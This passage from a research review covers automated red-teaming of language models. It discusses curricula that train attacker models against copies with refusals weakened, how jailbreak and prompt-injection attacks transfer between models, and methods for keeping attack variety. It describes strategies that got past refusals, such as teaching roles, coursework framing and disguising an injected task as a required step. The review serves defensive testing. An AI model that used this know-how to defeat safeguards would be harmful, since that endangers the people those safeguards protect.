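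| B's share of prompts | Groups with a B prompt | Groups with a successful B prompt | Chance that B never succeeds in 400 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47% | 23% | Almost zero |
| 0.1% | 6.2% | 2.5% | 0.004% |
| 0.01% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 36% |
| 0.001% | 0.06% | 0.03% | 90% |

If B starts at 0.1% of prompts, it has a good chance of recovering. When one B prompt and three A prompts succeed in a group, each success has an advantage of about +3.9. Advantages in a group add up to zero, so the 63 A prompts have a total advantage of about −3.9. Even if B's share never rose, about ten B prompts would succeed over 400 groups. If B starts at 0.001%, the last stage will probably never produce a working B prompt. For a run of this length, B is at risk of not recovering once its starting share is as low as about one prompt in ten thousand.

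B can also stay rare because A improves. The attacker keeps producing A prompts that work, so it learns which versions of A do best on the real target. If it raises A's success rate from 5% to 40% before B has recovered, B loses its advantage and the reward no longer makes it more common. The testers would see the same attack success rate as if the attacker had found B, and the developer would then repair A and leave B open.

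A KL penalty does little to stop B from disappearing once B is already rare. If the original attacker wrote A and B equally often, the divergence rises only from 0.64 to 0.69 as B falls from 1% of prompts to 0.1%.

### How simpler learners behave

Researchers have proved results about a much simpler learner, which gives each of a few fixed actions a probability. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) describes its standard update, softmax policy gradient. The push towards an action is its current probability multiplied by the amount its reward exceeds the average. In the example above, the push towards B is 0.0875 when both families are equally common and 0.00035, or 250 times weaker, when B's share is 0.1%.

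An example in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) shows that a bad start can greatly slow learning. When a learner with three actions began with a probability of 5% on the best action and 1% on a worse one, it was close to the optimum after 100 updates. With those two probabilities swapped, it first moved towards the worse action and needed more than 7,000 updates to escape.

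A learner that has to discover rewards by sampling also reaches the best action eventually, but it too can be very slow after a bad start. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proves the eventual convergence, and *Small steps no more* (2025) extends the guarantee to any learning rate.

Faster methods can fail permanently. Mei and colleagues proved that natural policy gradient, the prototype for PPO and similar methods, can settle on any action, including the worst, when it learns from its own samples. It gives too much probability to the actions it happens to sample, and then samples them even more often. Their remedy is to run several learners and use the best one. Red-teamers could similarly run several curricula independently and pool the attacks.

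These proofs don't apply directly to language models, where training on one prompt also changes the probability of related prompts. B may become more common without being sampled if it resembles the successful A prompts, or disappear faster if it resembles prompts that failed.

### Restoring refusals step by step

A 2009 paper by Bengio and colleagues gave curriculum learning its name. A 2020 survey by Narvekar and colleagues covers reinforcement learning in which the curriculum varies the goal, the starting state or another feature of the task. Curriculum of Models, the method of Burzyński and colleagues, instead keeps the task the same and changes the model under attack.

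The curriculum has six versions of the real target, with the refusal-removing adapter at 100%, 80%, 60%, 40%, 20% and 0% strength. The attacker moves to the next version when a group's average score reaches 60 out of 100. Once it reaches the real target, it stays there for the rest of its 400 steps. The KL penalty measures distance from the original attacker, as the argument for full correction requires.

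The researchers first trained a separate attacker for each of several hazardous-chemistry requests. The table shows the share of single attempts that got a complete answer from the real target, averaged over three runs per request.

| Real target | Curriculum | PRBO | Direct training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, without reasoning | 0.4% to 50% | 10% on one request, 0% on three | 0% on all four |
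| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | 0.3% to 34% | 0% on all four | 0% on all four |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% to 61% | At most 0.1% | 16% on one request, 0% on three |

The curriculum had the highest average in all twelve cases. Its lowest scores on Gemma mostly reflect incomplete answers. Without reasoning, 90% to 98% of attempts met at least one of the six content criteria, so the attacker had learned to get past the real target's refusals even where it rarely got everything it asked for.

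These requests favour a curriculum because the researchers chose ones that were hard on the real target and easy on the weakened copy. The four Gemma requests, which the researchers also tried on gpt-oss-120b, give a fairer comparison. Direct training worked on three of them, averaging 89% success against 86% for the curriculum. On the fourth, direct training never succeeded and the curriculum reached 71%.

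So where both methods could learn, practising on weakened copies lowered the success rate little or not at all. This is the closest the study comes to testing whether the weak stages have a lasting effect. But Burzyński and colleagues don't compare the attack families that the two kinds of attacker used. In the invented example, an attacker stuck with an improved version of A could have the same success rate as one that had found B.

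### When one attacker learns many requests

The ranking changed when the researchers trained one attacker on eight requests together and tested it on 39 others. In this setup, the curriculum tracked each request separately, so the attacker could face the real target on an easy request while still training against a weakened copy on a hard one.

| Real target | Curriculum | PRBO | Direct training |
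|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, without reasoning | 44.2% | 60.0% | 7.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 54.3% | 62.8% | 56.4% |

PRBO did best on both targets. On gpt-oss-120b, the curriculum did slightly worse than direct training. On Gemma, direct training had a low average because two of its three runs had almost no success, though the third did learn something.

The reversal may have happened because the easier requests made the weakened copies less necessary, which Burzyński and colleagues call a natural curriculum. PRBO could use successes on the real target from the first step, while the curriculum did not use the real target until each request had passed through every weakened copy.

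The curriculum's lower scores could also be due to lasting damage from the weak stages or to less training on the real target. Training on gpt-oss-120b lasted only 200 steps, and each step on a weakened copy left one fewer for the real target. Giving both attackers the same number of steps on the real target would help separate these explanations.

### Step size, threshold and variety

The researchers varied the curriculum's settings on one further request to Gemma, with three runs per setting. When they used only three versions of the target, at 100%, 50% and 0% strength, every attacker reached the real target and then failed against it. Six versions worked reliably, and eleven were no better. An attacker can therefore do well against a half-weakened copy without learning anything it can build on against the real target.

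Lowering the advancement threshold from 60 to 20 made one of the three attackers fail before it reached the real target. Thresholds from 40 to 90 all gave high final scores, although at 90 the attackers took nearly twice as many steps to get there as at 60. The higher threshold meant longer practice on weakened copies but didn't lower the final score, which is some evidence against strong lasting harm to the success rate. A tester worried about variety could still use a threshold of 40, which gives attackers less time to narrow their range of attacks, with no apparent drop in the final score.

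Final scores were similar for every KL penalty weight from 0 to 1, so they didn't reveal that two of the three attackers trained without a penalty had collapsed to near-zero entropy. Entropy measures how unpredictable an attacker's next word is, so these attackers were writing almost the same prompt every time.

A weight of 2 kept the attacker too close to its starting point, and two of the three runs failed before reaching the real target. Testers therefore have a fairly wide range to choose from. Within it, they have to measure variety directly, because they can't tell from the success rate which setting preserved more of it.

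### What the attackers ended up writing

Burzyński and colleagues looked at successful prompts from their runs against Gemma with reasoning. Attackers trained separately on different requests arrived at similar strategies. They often gave the target an expert or teaching role and presented the request as coursework or academic research.

This agreement could mean that the last stage reliably finds Gemma's main weakness, that all the attackers inherited the same tendencies from their common starting model, or that the weakened copies steered them all in the same direction. Prompts from a successful direct run would help separate these explanations, but direct training never succeeded on these requests.

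In the one run that the researchers followed stage by stage, the attacker did not stay with the adversarial scenarios that had worked first, which counts against the most extreme form of path dependence. But the tutoring scenario that it used on the real target at step 309 had already appeared at step 114, against the copy with the adapter at 40% strength. The last stage seems to have refined a strategy that the attacker had chosen before it attacked the real target. The evidence is thin, since the researchers show only one high-scoring prompt per stage.

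### How the first target decided the outcome

Yin and colleagues provide the clearest example of a final result that depends on an earlier target. They trained prompt-injection attackers, all Qwen models with 4 billion parameters, against sequences of separate OpenAI models. They trained the attackers on the GitHub tasks in AgentDyn, a benchmark of 560 injection cases, and tested them on the whole benchmark.

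| Training sequence | Real target | Success in one try | Success in ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna only | GPT-5.6-Luna | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, then GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5-nano, then GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-5.6-Luna | 66.3% | 87.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra only | GPT-5.6-Terra | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5-nano, then GPT-5.6-Terra | GPT-5.6-Terra | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, GPT-5.6-Luna, then GPT-5.6-Terra | GPT-5.6-Terra | 18.3% | 45.0% |

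Finishing on the real target did not erase the difference between the two sequences that end on GPT-5.6-Luna. They use the same attacker, training cases and algorithm and differ only in their first target, yet ten-try success is 87.5% in one and 1.4% in the other.

To explain the results for Terra, the researchers froze each attacker before the last stage and let it make 1,800 attempts against Terra. The attacker that had trained only on GPT-5-nano never succeeded. The one that had also trained on Luna succeeded in 1.9% of attempts, and further training raised its ten-try success rate on the training tasks from 6.1% to 58.3%. An intermediate target only has to prepare the attacker to succeed occasionally against the next one for further training to work.

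Yin and colleagues also show what each attacker wrote for one test case. The attacker trained on GPT-4o-mini tried to cancel the user's task and replace it with its own. The one trained on GPT-5-nano presented its task as a required step in the user's task. It kept that approach through the later stages, while its text became calmer and shorter. In this case, the first target determined the attack family, and later training improved the attacker's use of it.

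All the attackers began as the same model with the same instructions, so the one trained on GPT-4o-mini could have learned the approach that worked. Training on GPT-4o-mini may have removed that approach, or it may never have made it common enough to find, since the untrained attacker failed on Luna too. If inserting GPT-5-nano between GPT-4o-mini and Luna restored the high success rate, the damage would be reversible. Yin and colleagues didn't try that sequence, and they report no repeated runs of the sequences they did try.

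PISmith rewards entropy instead of using a KL penalty to pull the attacker back towards its original behaviour. This did not solve the problem for the attacker trained on GPT-4o-mini. Random variation in wording can produce many versions of the same approach without producing a different one.

### What the curriculum leaves open about coverage

A good starting point let the attacker find an attack that works on the real target. Yin and colleagues don't measure how many families of attack the attacker found or missed, but the one-try and ten-try success rates give a hint. If every attempt on Terra had an independent 18.3% chance of success, ten tries would succeed in 87% of cases, but they succeeded in only 45%. Some cases may be much harder than others, or the ten prompts for a case may be so alike that they tend to fail together. Counting the distinct strategies in each set of ten would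 show which explanation matters more.

Training on the harder target, Terra, did not make the attacker worse on the easier one, Luna. Its success rate on Luna within ten tries rose from 87.5% to 93.8% after the Terra stage. The attacker also worked on six models outside its training sequence. With ten tries, it succeeded in 21.8% of cases on Gemini 3.6 Flash, 47.3% on GPT-6-Luna and 95.4% on DeepSeek V4 Flash, while the untrained attacker never exceeded 0.2%. It also succeeded in 87.1% of cases on another of the six, a Qwen model specially trained to resist prompt injection.

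These results show that the attacker learned more than the quirks of the models it trained on. They are weaker evidence about coverage, because one widely shared weakness could account for all of them. Success also depended on the kind of task. On GPT-6-Luna, the success rate was 80.0% for GitHub tasks, the kind used in training, but 15.0% for shopping tasks. On a different benchmark, AgentDojo, the Terra attacker succeeded against Terra in 29.9% of cases, and the attacker from the Luna stage did so against Luna in 72.5%.

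A trained attacker can also be the starting point for training on a new target. Yin and colleagues continued training the Terra attacker on Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, and its ten-try success rate on that model rose from 35.5% to 82.3%. On the next version, Muse Spark 1.3, which Meta describes as more resistant to prompt injection, the extra training raised success from 22.0% to 73.9%. On GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust model in its family, the Terra attacker reached only 7.3%. The researchers couldn't afford to train on that model, although by their own test a 7.3% success rate is enough to start another stage of training.

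Reusing attackers saves money, but it could also pass on blind spots. If training on GPT-5-nano made some family of attacks very rare, every attacker trained further from that run starts with the same gap. A tester who uses these attackers on several products would then miss the same weakness in all of them.

### One target, two at once, or one after the other

Horal, Pina and colleagues (2025), in *RedTWIZ*, compared training an attacker on one target, on a mixture of targets and on a sequence of targets. The attacker held five-turn conversations with a model to obtain malicious code or related explanations. They trained a small network to steer the attacker, without changing the attacker's weights. The table shows the success rate without steering and how many percentage points each kind of training added or removed.

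| Model under test | Success without steering | Change after training on Llama 3.1 8B, then Claude 3 Haiku | Change after training on both mixed | Change after training on Llama only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 59.5% | +5.5 | +4.75 | +3.75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.25% | 0 | +1.0 | +1.25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.75% | −1.5 | +5.25 | +2.5 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 75.25% | +0.5 | +2.25 | +0.5 |

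The attacker trained in sequence did best on Haiku, its last target, but lost its small gain on Llama and fell below the unsteered attacker on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Taken at face value, these results suggest that the last stage overwrote what the attacker learned in the first and reduced its general skill somewhat. The mixture had the best average. But most of the differences are only a few points, and the researchers report no repeated runs.

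The experiment also leaves out the mechanism behind path dependence. In online training, an attacker that stops using a strategy also stops generating data about it. This network learned from recorded conversations, so a strategy that it stopped using still appeared in its training data. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether a live curriculum would make an attacker lose attacks permanently.

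Another test by Horal and colleagues shows how a success rate can hide a loss of variety. After 200 attempts spread evenly across seven types of attack on Llama 3.1 8B, a planner chose which types to use for the next 200. Two selection rules each reached 84% success in those later attempts. One rule, which gives a bonus to rarely tried options, used every type at least four times. The other, Thompson sampling, draws at random from its current estimates of each type's success rate. It never used two of the seven types, one of which had worked in 25 of 28 attempts in a separate run that used all the types evenly.

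On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rule with the bonus reached 65.5%, compared with 70.5% for Thompson sampling, so preserving variety can reduce performance. Testers can accept that loss more easily when they choose among named attack types, because they can see which ones have fallen out of use. With an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, they have no list of attack types to check.

### Curricula in mathematics and coding

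Far more research covers curricula for teaching models mathematics and programming, and its findings conflict on whether to start with easy problems. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) traces the mixed results back to neural-network studies of the 1990s. It also describes a recent theoretical analysis that found a curriculum can need fewer samples than training directly on hard tasks.

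In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models on programming problems in different orders. Models that went from easy to hard learned faster and did better on easy problems, but tended to do worse on harder ones. The researchers attribute this to a model's output becoming less varied during training, so a model that starts with easy problems uses up its exploration on tasks it can already solve. Starting with medium problems gave a better balance. Starting with hard ones made results vary widely between runs, because learning depended on a few lucky successes. Many of the differences were small.

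*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) recommends the opposite order. It argues that problems that are too hard cause aggressive updates and a rapid loss of variety, and that going from easy to hard prevents this. The two findings are compatible if both extremes do harm. Yin and colleagues compromise similarly by picking the most robust available target on which the attacker still sometimes succeeds.

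Mixing easy and hard problems doesn't reliably help either. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 256 hard mathematics problems, with and without 256 easier ones. Adding the easier problems sped up early progress on the hard ones, but the model eventually solved fewer of them than when it trained on the hard ones alone. Training kept improving answers that already earned reward at the expense of finding new ones, an effect called ray interference. When the model trained on one hard problem and one closely related easy problem, the interference was weaker, but the model still took longer to learn the hard problem than it did without the easy one. Rewarding entropy made the model's output increasingly random without making the hard problems solvable.

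That experiment resembles training on a weak and a strong target at the same time. RL-Hammer does this, and it never succeeded against Luna or Terra in Yin and colleagues' tests. AUTO-RT also combines two targets and did benefit, but it rewards a strategy more for beating both models than for beating only the weakened copy. There is no such extra reward when the two targets supply separate training examples.

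The loss of variety can also spread to problems the model has never solved. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) compared samples from models during training with the same number of samples from the untrained model. The models in training solved problems faster at first but eventually solved fewer in total. They also gave fewer different answers to problems that remained unsolved. Those problems had provided no reward, so the loss of variety must have come from training on the solved ones. *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (2026) summarises related evidence that this kind of training can make a model lose correct answers it could once give.

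If the same effect occurs in red-teaming, success on a weakened target would reduce the range of attacks an attacker tries on the real one. The effect could be stronger than in mathematics, because a correct method for easy problems is still correct for harder ones, but a weakened target can reward attacks that fail completely on the real target.

This narrowing can be avoided. Song and colleagues gave a bonus for answers that had rarely appeared before, and the best versions of their method improved accuracy and variety. In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025), a bonus based on the model's internal activations eliminated the loss of variety. Both bonuses reward differences in substance, unlike PISmith's entropy bonus. Song and colleagues could count answers because each mathematics problem had fewer than 50 different ones on average. To copy this counting method,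 red-teamers would need a reliable way to sort prompts into attack families.

Researchers can also make the task easier without changing the target. Qu and colleagues gave their model the opening of a correct solution to each hard problem, and what it learned carried over to the same problems without the hint. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the attack on safety classifiers mentioned earlier, applies a similar idea to red-teaming. As Burzyński and colleagues describe it, the method starts with a corrupted version of the harmful request, which is easier to get past the classifier, and gradually restores the original text. The classifier stays the same throughout, so every success is against the real safeguard.

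## Do attacks learned on weaker models work on stronger ones?

A curriculum still ends with training on the real target. Some testers can't afford that last stage, or their attacker gets no reward during it, so they have to train the attacker on other models and hope its attacks transfer. Researchers have studied transfer for longer in image classifiers than in language models, and that older work bears on how weak a surrogate should be.

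### Shared weaknesses in image classifiers

An adversarial example is an image with changes that people hardly notice but that make a classifier mislabel it. Examples made for one classifier often fool others with different designs and training images.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) traced this to brittle features, patterns that help predict the right label but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. The researchers altered each training image until a standard classifier assigned it to a different class, then gave it that class as its label, so every label looked wrong to a person. A new classifier trained on these images still sorted 43.7% of ordinary test images into the correct one of ten classes. It must have learned from the brittle features, since the visible content of its training images did not match their labels.

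Ilyas and colleagues then trained five classifier designs on images altered to fool one particular network. That network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images. So attacks seem to transfer when two models have learned the same brittle features. The researchers also mention adversarial examples that another researcher, Nakkiran, built specifically not to transfer, so some attacks work on only one model.

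Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, asked which classifier makes the best source of attacks. They used versions of one network with different amounts of adversarial training, which teaches a classifier to resist images altered by up to a chosen amount, ε. They then altered images to make each version give a specific wrong label, and tested those images on other classifiers. The table shows how often the other classifier gave that label.

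| Classifier under attack | Undefended source (ε = 0) | Slightly robust source (ε = 0.1) | More robust source (ε = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| DenseNet121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

Attacks transferred best to VGG16 and DenseNet121, which are convolutional networks, when the source was slightly robust, and to ViT and CLIP, which are transformers, when it was somewhat more robust. Springer and colleagues think an undefended source relies on many brittle features that other networks don't share, while a very robust one ignores features that they do use. To check this, they altered images so that the source's internal representation matched that of an unrelated image, then measured how similar the two images' representations were in VGG16. The similarity rose from 0.333 with an undefended source to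 0.528 with a slightly robust one (ε = 0.1), then fell back to 0.333 with a very robust one (ε = 5).

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, explain the peak as a trade-off. Stronger adversarial training makes the source smoother, meaning that the best direction to alter an image changes less from one point to the next. This helps attacks transfer, but that direction also matches the best direction on the target less closely. When they compared other ways of training a source, attacks from the smoothest source did not always transfer best, and the ranking of methods differed between two sets of images.

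### How far to weaken a surrogate

Red-teamers need surrogates when the real target is well defended, a case Springer and colleagues also tested. Attacks made on an undefended source model did not transfer to classifiers with strong adversarial training, but transfer success rose substantially as the source became more robust. If language models behave similarly, testers should weaken a copy only enough for the attacker to learn. This fits AUTO-RT's finding that weakening the copy past a certain point brought no further gain. It also fits the failure of the curriculum that jumped straight from a half-weakened copy to the real target.

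Image classifiers are an imperfect analogy for weakened copies. The classifiers were trained separately, while a weakened copy starts with the real target's weights and keeps most of what the target learned. Mismatched features should therefore matter less for a copy than for a separate, weaker model. A copy's main drawback is that it lacks the target's refusals, and image classifiers have nothing comparable.

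Image attacks also use the source model differently from attackers trained with GRPO. An image attack uses the source's gradients to decide how to change each pixel, so it matters how well they agree with the target's gradients. An attacker trained with GRPO gets only scores and can write any prompt. Language models may also have a best level of weakening, but we can't work it out from the image results. Testers could look for it by training attackers on copies of the target with the refusal-removing adapter at different strengths, then trying each attacker on the real target without further training.

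### Do attacks transfer better from hard models to easy ones?

Transluce, the research group that trained attackers with PRBO, published a comparison across language models in September 2025. The attackers in this comparison learned by direct sampling, so their reward came from the training model's answers, with no probability weighting.

| Model used in training | Model under test | Attack success rate |
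|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Grok 4 | 92% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Claude Sonnet 4 | 26% |
| gpt-oss-20b | GPT-5-thinking | 5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Claude Opus 4.1 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | gpt-oss-20b | 73% |

An attacker trained on a small open-weight model can do very well on a large commercial one, or fail completely. Knowing who developed the target doesn't help much to predict which will happen, since the same attacker succeeded 26% of the time on one Anthropic model and never on another.

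The one pair of models with results in both directions fits the idea that attacks transfer better from hard models to easy ones. The transfer rate was 73% from Sonnet 4 to gpt-oss-20b and 26% the other way. The 92% rate from gpt-oss-20b to Grok 4 also fits if Grok 4 was the easier of the two to attack. That is possible even though Grok 4 is far larger, because larger models aren't necessarily more robust. To check, testers would need a separate measure of difficulty, such as an untrained attacker's success rate on each model, because judging difficulty by the transfer rates would make the idea true by definition.

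Even the gap between 73% and 26% may say little about what the two attackers learned. Take 10,000 invented prompts, of which 4,000 work on a weaker model, 400 work on a stronger one, and 300 work on both. Only 7.5% of the weaker model's attacks transfer to the stronger model, while 75% of the stronger model's attacks transfer to the weaker one. Both percentages count the same 300 prompts. For any fixed set of prompts,

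hard-to-easy transfer ÷ easy-to-hard transfer = attacks that work on the easy model ÷ attacks that work on the hard model

The right side is above 1 whenever one model is easier to attack than the other. Hard-to-easy transfer is therefore always higher, whether or not training against harder models produces better attacks.

The hard-to-easy rate is still more useful for detecting distortion. In the example, 100 of the stronger model's 400 attacks fail on the weaker model, so an attacker trained on the weaker model would get no reward for a quarter of what it should find. If nesting held and all 400 worked on both models, the hard-to-easy rate would rise from 75% to 100%, but the easy-to-hard rate would rise only from 7.5% to 10%, which testers could easily overlook. Yet testers measure the easy-to-hard rate when they train on a surrogate and count how many of its attacks work on the real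 target.

If Transluce's attacker trained on Sonnet 4 beat that model in more than 73% of the same test cases, it must have found some attacks that work on Sonnet 4 but fail on gpt-oss-20b.

Only a comparison on the same target can show whether training against harder models produces better attackers. The prompt-injection attacker described earlier did slightly better on GPT-5.6-Luna after training on the harder GPT-5.6-Terra, but extra training of any kind might have helped.

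Ready-made attacks can also fail completely on a robust model. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* describes a test in which the research organisation FAR.AI combined publicly known jailbreaks and a few of its own into about 1,500 composite attacks. Hundreds of them worked on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker trained on either of the two weaker models could earn a lot of reward for combinations that are useless against the stronger ones. The test can't show which other attacks would work on the stronger models, because it used only what people already knew.

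Search methods may transfer better than finished prompts do. In *Claudini*, coding agents developed attack algorithms on unrelated surrogate models, and those algorithms worked well when run against a model hardened against prompt injection.

### Adding up rewards from several models

Transluce also trained attackers on the sum of their rewards from several models, which improved transfer. Suppose attack A works 60% of the time on each of three surrogates, while attack B always works on the first surrogate and never on the other two. An attacker trained only on the first surrogate would learn B. With summed rewards, A averages 1.8 and B averages 1.0, so the attacker learns A, which has a better chance of working on an unfamiliar model.

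Summing the reward across surrogates is sensible for someone who wants one attack that works on a new model. It is less suitable for listing a particular model's weaknesses, because a fourth model might share the first surrogate's weakness, which the attacker has learned from the summed reward to neglect. Summing removes some of the attacks that work only on a surrogate, but it doesn't reward attacks that fail on every surrogate and work on the real target.

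### What predicts transfer between language models

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) looked for a way to predict which attacks will transfer. They combined 33 known jailbreaks with 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers per prompt from each of 20 open-weight models. A judge scored every answer from 0 to 1. A prompt's strength is the average score of its answers on the source model. The prompt counts as a success on another model if any of its ten answers there scores at least 0.5.

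To measure how similar two models are, the researchers gave both of them 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded their internal activations at the end of each prompt. In each model, they found the 100 other prompts with the closest activations to each prompt. The similarity score is the number of neighbour pairs found in both models divided by the number found in either. Two models score highly if they group prompts the same way, even when their activations have different sizes.

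They summarised transfer with the AUROC, which here is the chance that a prompt that works on the second model was stronger on the first than a prompt that fails on the second. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect prediction. Strength on the first model was a good predictor for every pair of very similar models, but results varied widely for less similar pairs. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

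The AUROC is more relevant to distortion than an average success rate is, because it depends on the order of the prompts. But Angell and colleagues averaged the two directions for each pair of models, so their results don't show whether rankings transfer better from hard models to easy ones than the reverse.

Similarity could be misleading for weakened copies. It is measured only on harmless requests, and a careful edit mainly changes how a model reacts to harmful ones, so a copy that never refuses could score almost as high as a perfect duplicate. Strength would also be less useful, because plain requests would be the strongest prompts on such a copy but are among the weakest on a well-defended target. The AUROC could then fall below 0.5 even though the two models represent ordinary text in nearly the same way. The study included no weakened copies, so this is a prediction.

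Angell and colleagues also made models more similar on purpose. They collected a target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions and fine-tuned a model from another family to imitate them, mixing in 5,120 of that model's own refusals to preserve its safeguards. With Gemma 2 27B as the target and Qwen 2.5 14B as the imitator, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs they tried, attacks that were strong on the imitator worked better on the target after this training.

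The improvement also held for new attacks that they optimised against the imitator. They used a weakened version of the imitator, with its refusals removed, only to write the harmful answers that the attack should aim for. They then searched for prompts that would draw those answers from the version with its refusals intact, so the attack still had to overcome refusals.

This approach could help testers who have no access to the target's weights, since they only need to ask the target harmless questions. But the researchers measured the share of the imitator's strong attacks that worked on the target. As in the example with 10,000 prompts, that share can rise without the imitator revealing many more of the target's own weaknesses. Imitating a model from the same family barely changed similarity, so there may be little to gain when the surrogate and target are already closely related.

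### Learning a mix of attacks on another model

In *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane*, Shukla, Ritik and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing proportions by having an algorithm learn how often to use each of 70 known types of jailbreak. Their main algorithm for comparing models, EXP3, starts with equal probabilities for all types. For each request, it draws one type and raises that type's probability if the attack succeeds. A success with a rarely drawn type counts for more, to make up for that type being tried less often.

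The researchers learned a mix on one model using about 9,000 requests, froze it, and used it to attack another model with 1,239 new requests. The table shows the results on Gemma 3 27B, with one attempt per request.

| Model on which EXP3 learned the mix | Success on Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 89% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 87% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 82% |

A mix learned on a model with less than half as many parameters did two percentage points worse, and the drop was even smaller for a mix learned on a model from a different family. These differences may be noise, since repeated runs of EXP3 in a related experiment had a standard deviation of about three points. The choice of surrogate made little difference, at least for this target.

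The mixes themselves may still have differed. The success rate of a mix is the average of its attack types' success rates, weighted by how often it uses each, so two quite different mixes of good attacks can score the same. Of the 70 types, 16 succeeded at least 60% of the time on average across the 15 models. The models also answered 44% of the test requests harmfully without any jailbreak. On targets this easy to attack, using the wrong mix lowers the success rate only slightly.

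The drop in success rate from transferring attacks could be much larger on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, where the most effective attack types differed from those on other models. One jailbreak averaged about 73% success across all the models but reached only 6% on gpt-oss-20b. A mix of attacks that Thompson sampling learned on gpt-oss-20b itself reached 49%.

Suppose a borrowed mix uses the 6% jailbreak for 95% of its attempts there and spends the other 5% on a type that works 49% of the time. About 8% of its attempts would succeed, and 70% of those successes would come from the 6% jailbreak. With an even split, 27.5% of attempts would succeed, and the 6% jailbreak would account for 11% of the successes. A developer who relied on the borrowed mix would fix the wrong weakness first, even though both types were still on the list.

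Testers can limit the damage by trying several different attack types on each request. When Shukla and colleagues drew five types without repeats from a mix learned on the target, average success was as high as 97%. They don't report this for borrowed mixes, but drawing without repeats should help there too, because a favourite type can take up only one of the five attempts. This improves the chance of finding some attack, but testers would still need to record which types succeeded to estimate proportions.

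The researchers also tried a mix learned on Llama 3.1 8B against Grok, a commercial model, and it succeeded 21% of the time. Results varied considerably with Grok's settings and the time of day, and the researchers didn't learn a mix on Grok itself for comparison. So it's unclear how much of the low rate came from a poor mix and how much from Grok's defences.

### Training one attacker for many goals

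Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, trained a Qwen3-8B attacker at NVIDIA to write its own prompts for new goals described in ordinary language, instead of choosing prompts from a list. They trained it with GRPO on 15 goals and held back six others for testing. They trained separate versions against Qwen3-8B itself, Gemma 3 12B and Mixtral 8x22B, then tested them on Qwen3-8B and Gemma.

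The attacker that did best in validation succeeded 85% of the time on average on the training goals, compared with 33.89% for the untrained model. It succeeded 29.35% of the time on held-out goals, compared with 20.87% for the untrained model. An attacker trained against Qwen3-8B did better on these, at 37.8%, so the attacker that does best on the training goals isn't necessarily the best on new ones. Success on some held-out goals also peaked before training ended.

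On the training goals, attackers that had trained against other models did less well on Gemma than on Qwen3-8B, but this gap did not appear on the held-out goals. The gap may exist because the two models differ in robustness, or because the attacker and Qwen3-8B began as the same model. Gemma also wasn't a completely unseen target, because Padmakumar and colleagues chose which versions to keep partly by their validation results on it.

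The attacker got much of its variety from its instructions. Each instruction included a specific example of the goal and a suggested way to disguise the request, which another model had written in advance, and the attacker often used both. This source of variety doesn't depend on the surrogate's reward, because the instructions still include disguises that seldom work on the surrogate. Even so, successful attacks from the untrained model were slightly more varied on average than those from the best of the trained attackers. A separate reward for variety helped in some runs and made others collapse.

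### The same model in a different setting

Attacks can fail to transfer even when the model's weights stay the same. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes attacks on gpt-oss-20b, first by itself and then as though it were partway through an agentic task (a series of steps towards a goal). Prompts that worked on the model alone did not reliably work in the agentic setting. So even an unweakened copy can be a poor surrogate if testers attack it in a bare chat but the product runs it as an agent.

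Safeguards around the model cause a similar loss. Transluce found that outside monitoring often caught attacks tuned on models without it.

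## Do many targets, or targets that keep improving, reduce the narrowing?

When a target never changes, an attacker that has found one good strategy can keep earning reward by repeating it. Testers can discourage this by training the attacker against varied targets, since a strategy that works on one may fail on another. They can also update the target during training, teaching it to refuse the attacks found so far. In self-play, the attacker and its targets train at the same time, and the targets earn reward for resisting.

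### How GPT-Red learns

OpenAI trained its attacker GPT-Red, mainly for prompt injection, by self-play against a group of targets (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, *GPT-Red*, July 2026). Each round begins with an ordinary task for an AI agent and a target drawn from the group. The attacker gets a goal, such as making the target leak private data, and may edit one thing the target will read, such as a search result or an e-mail.

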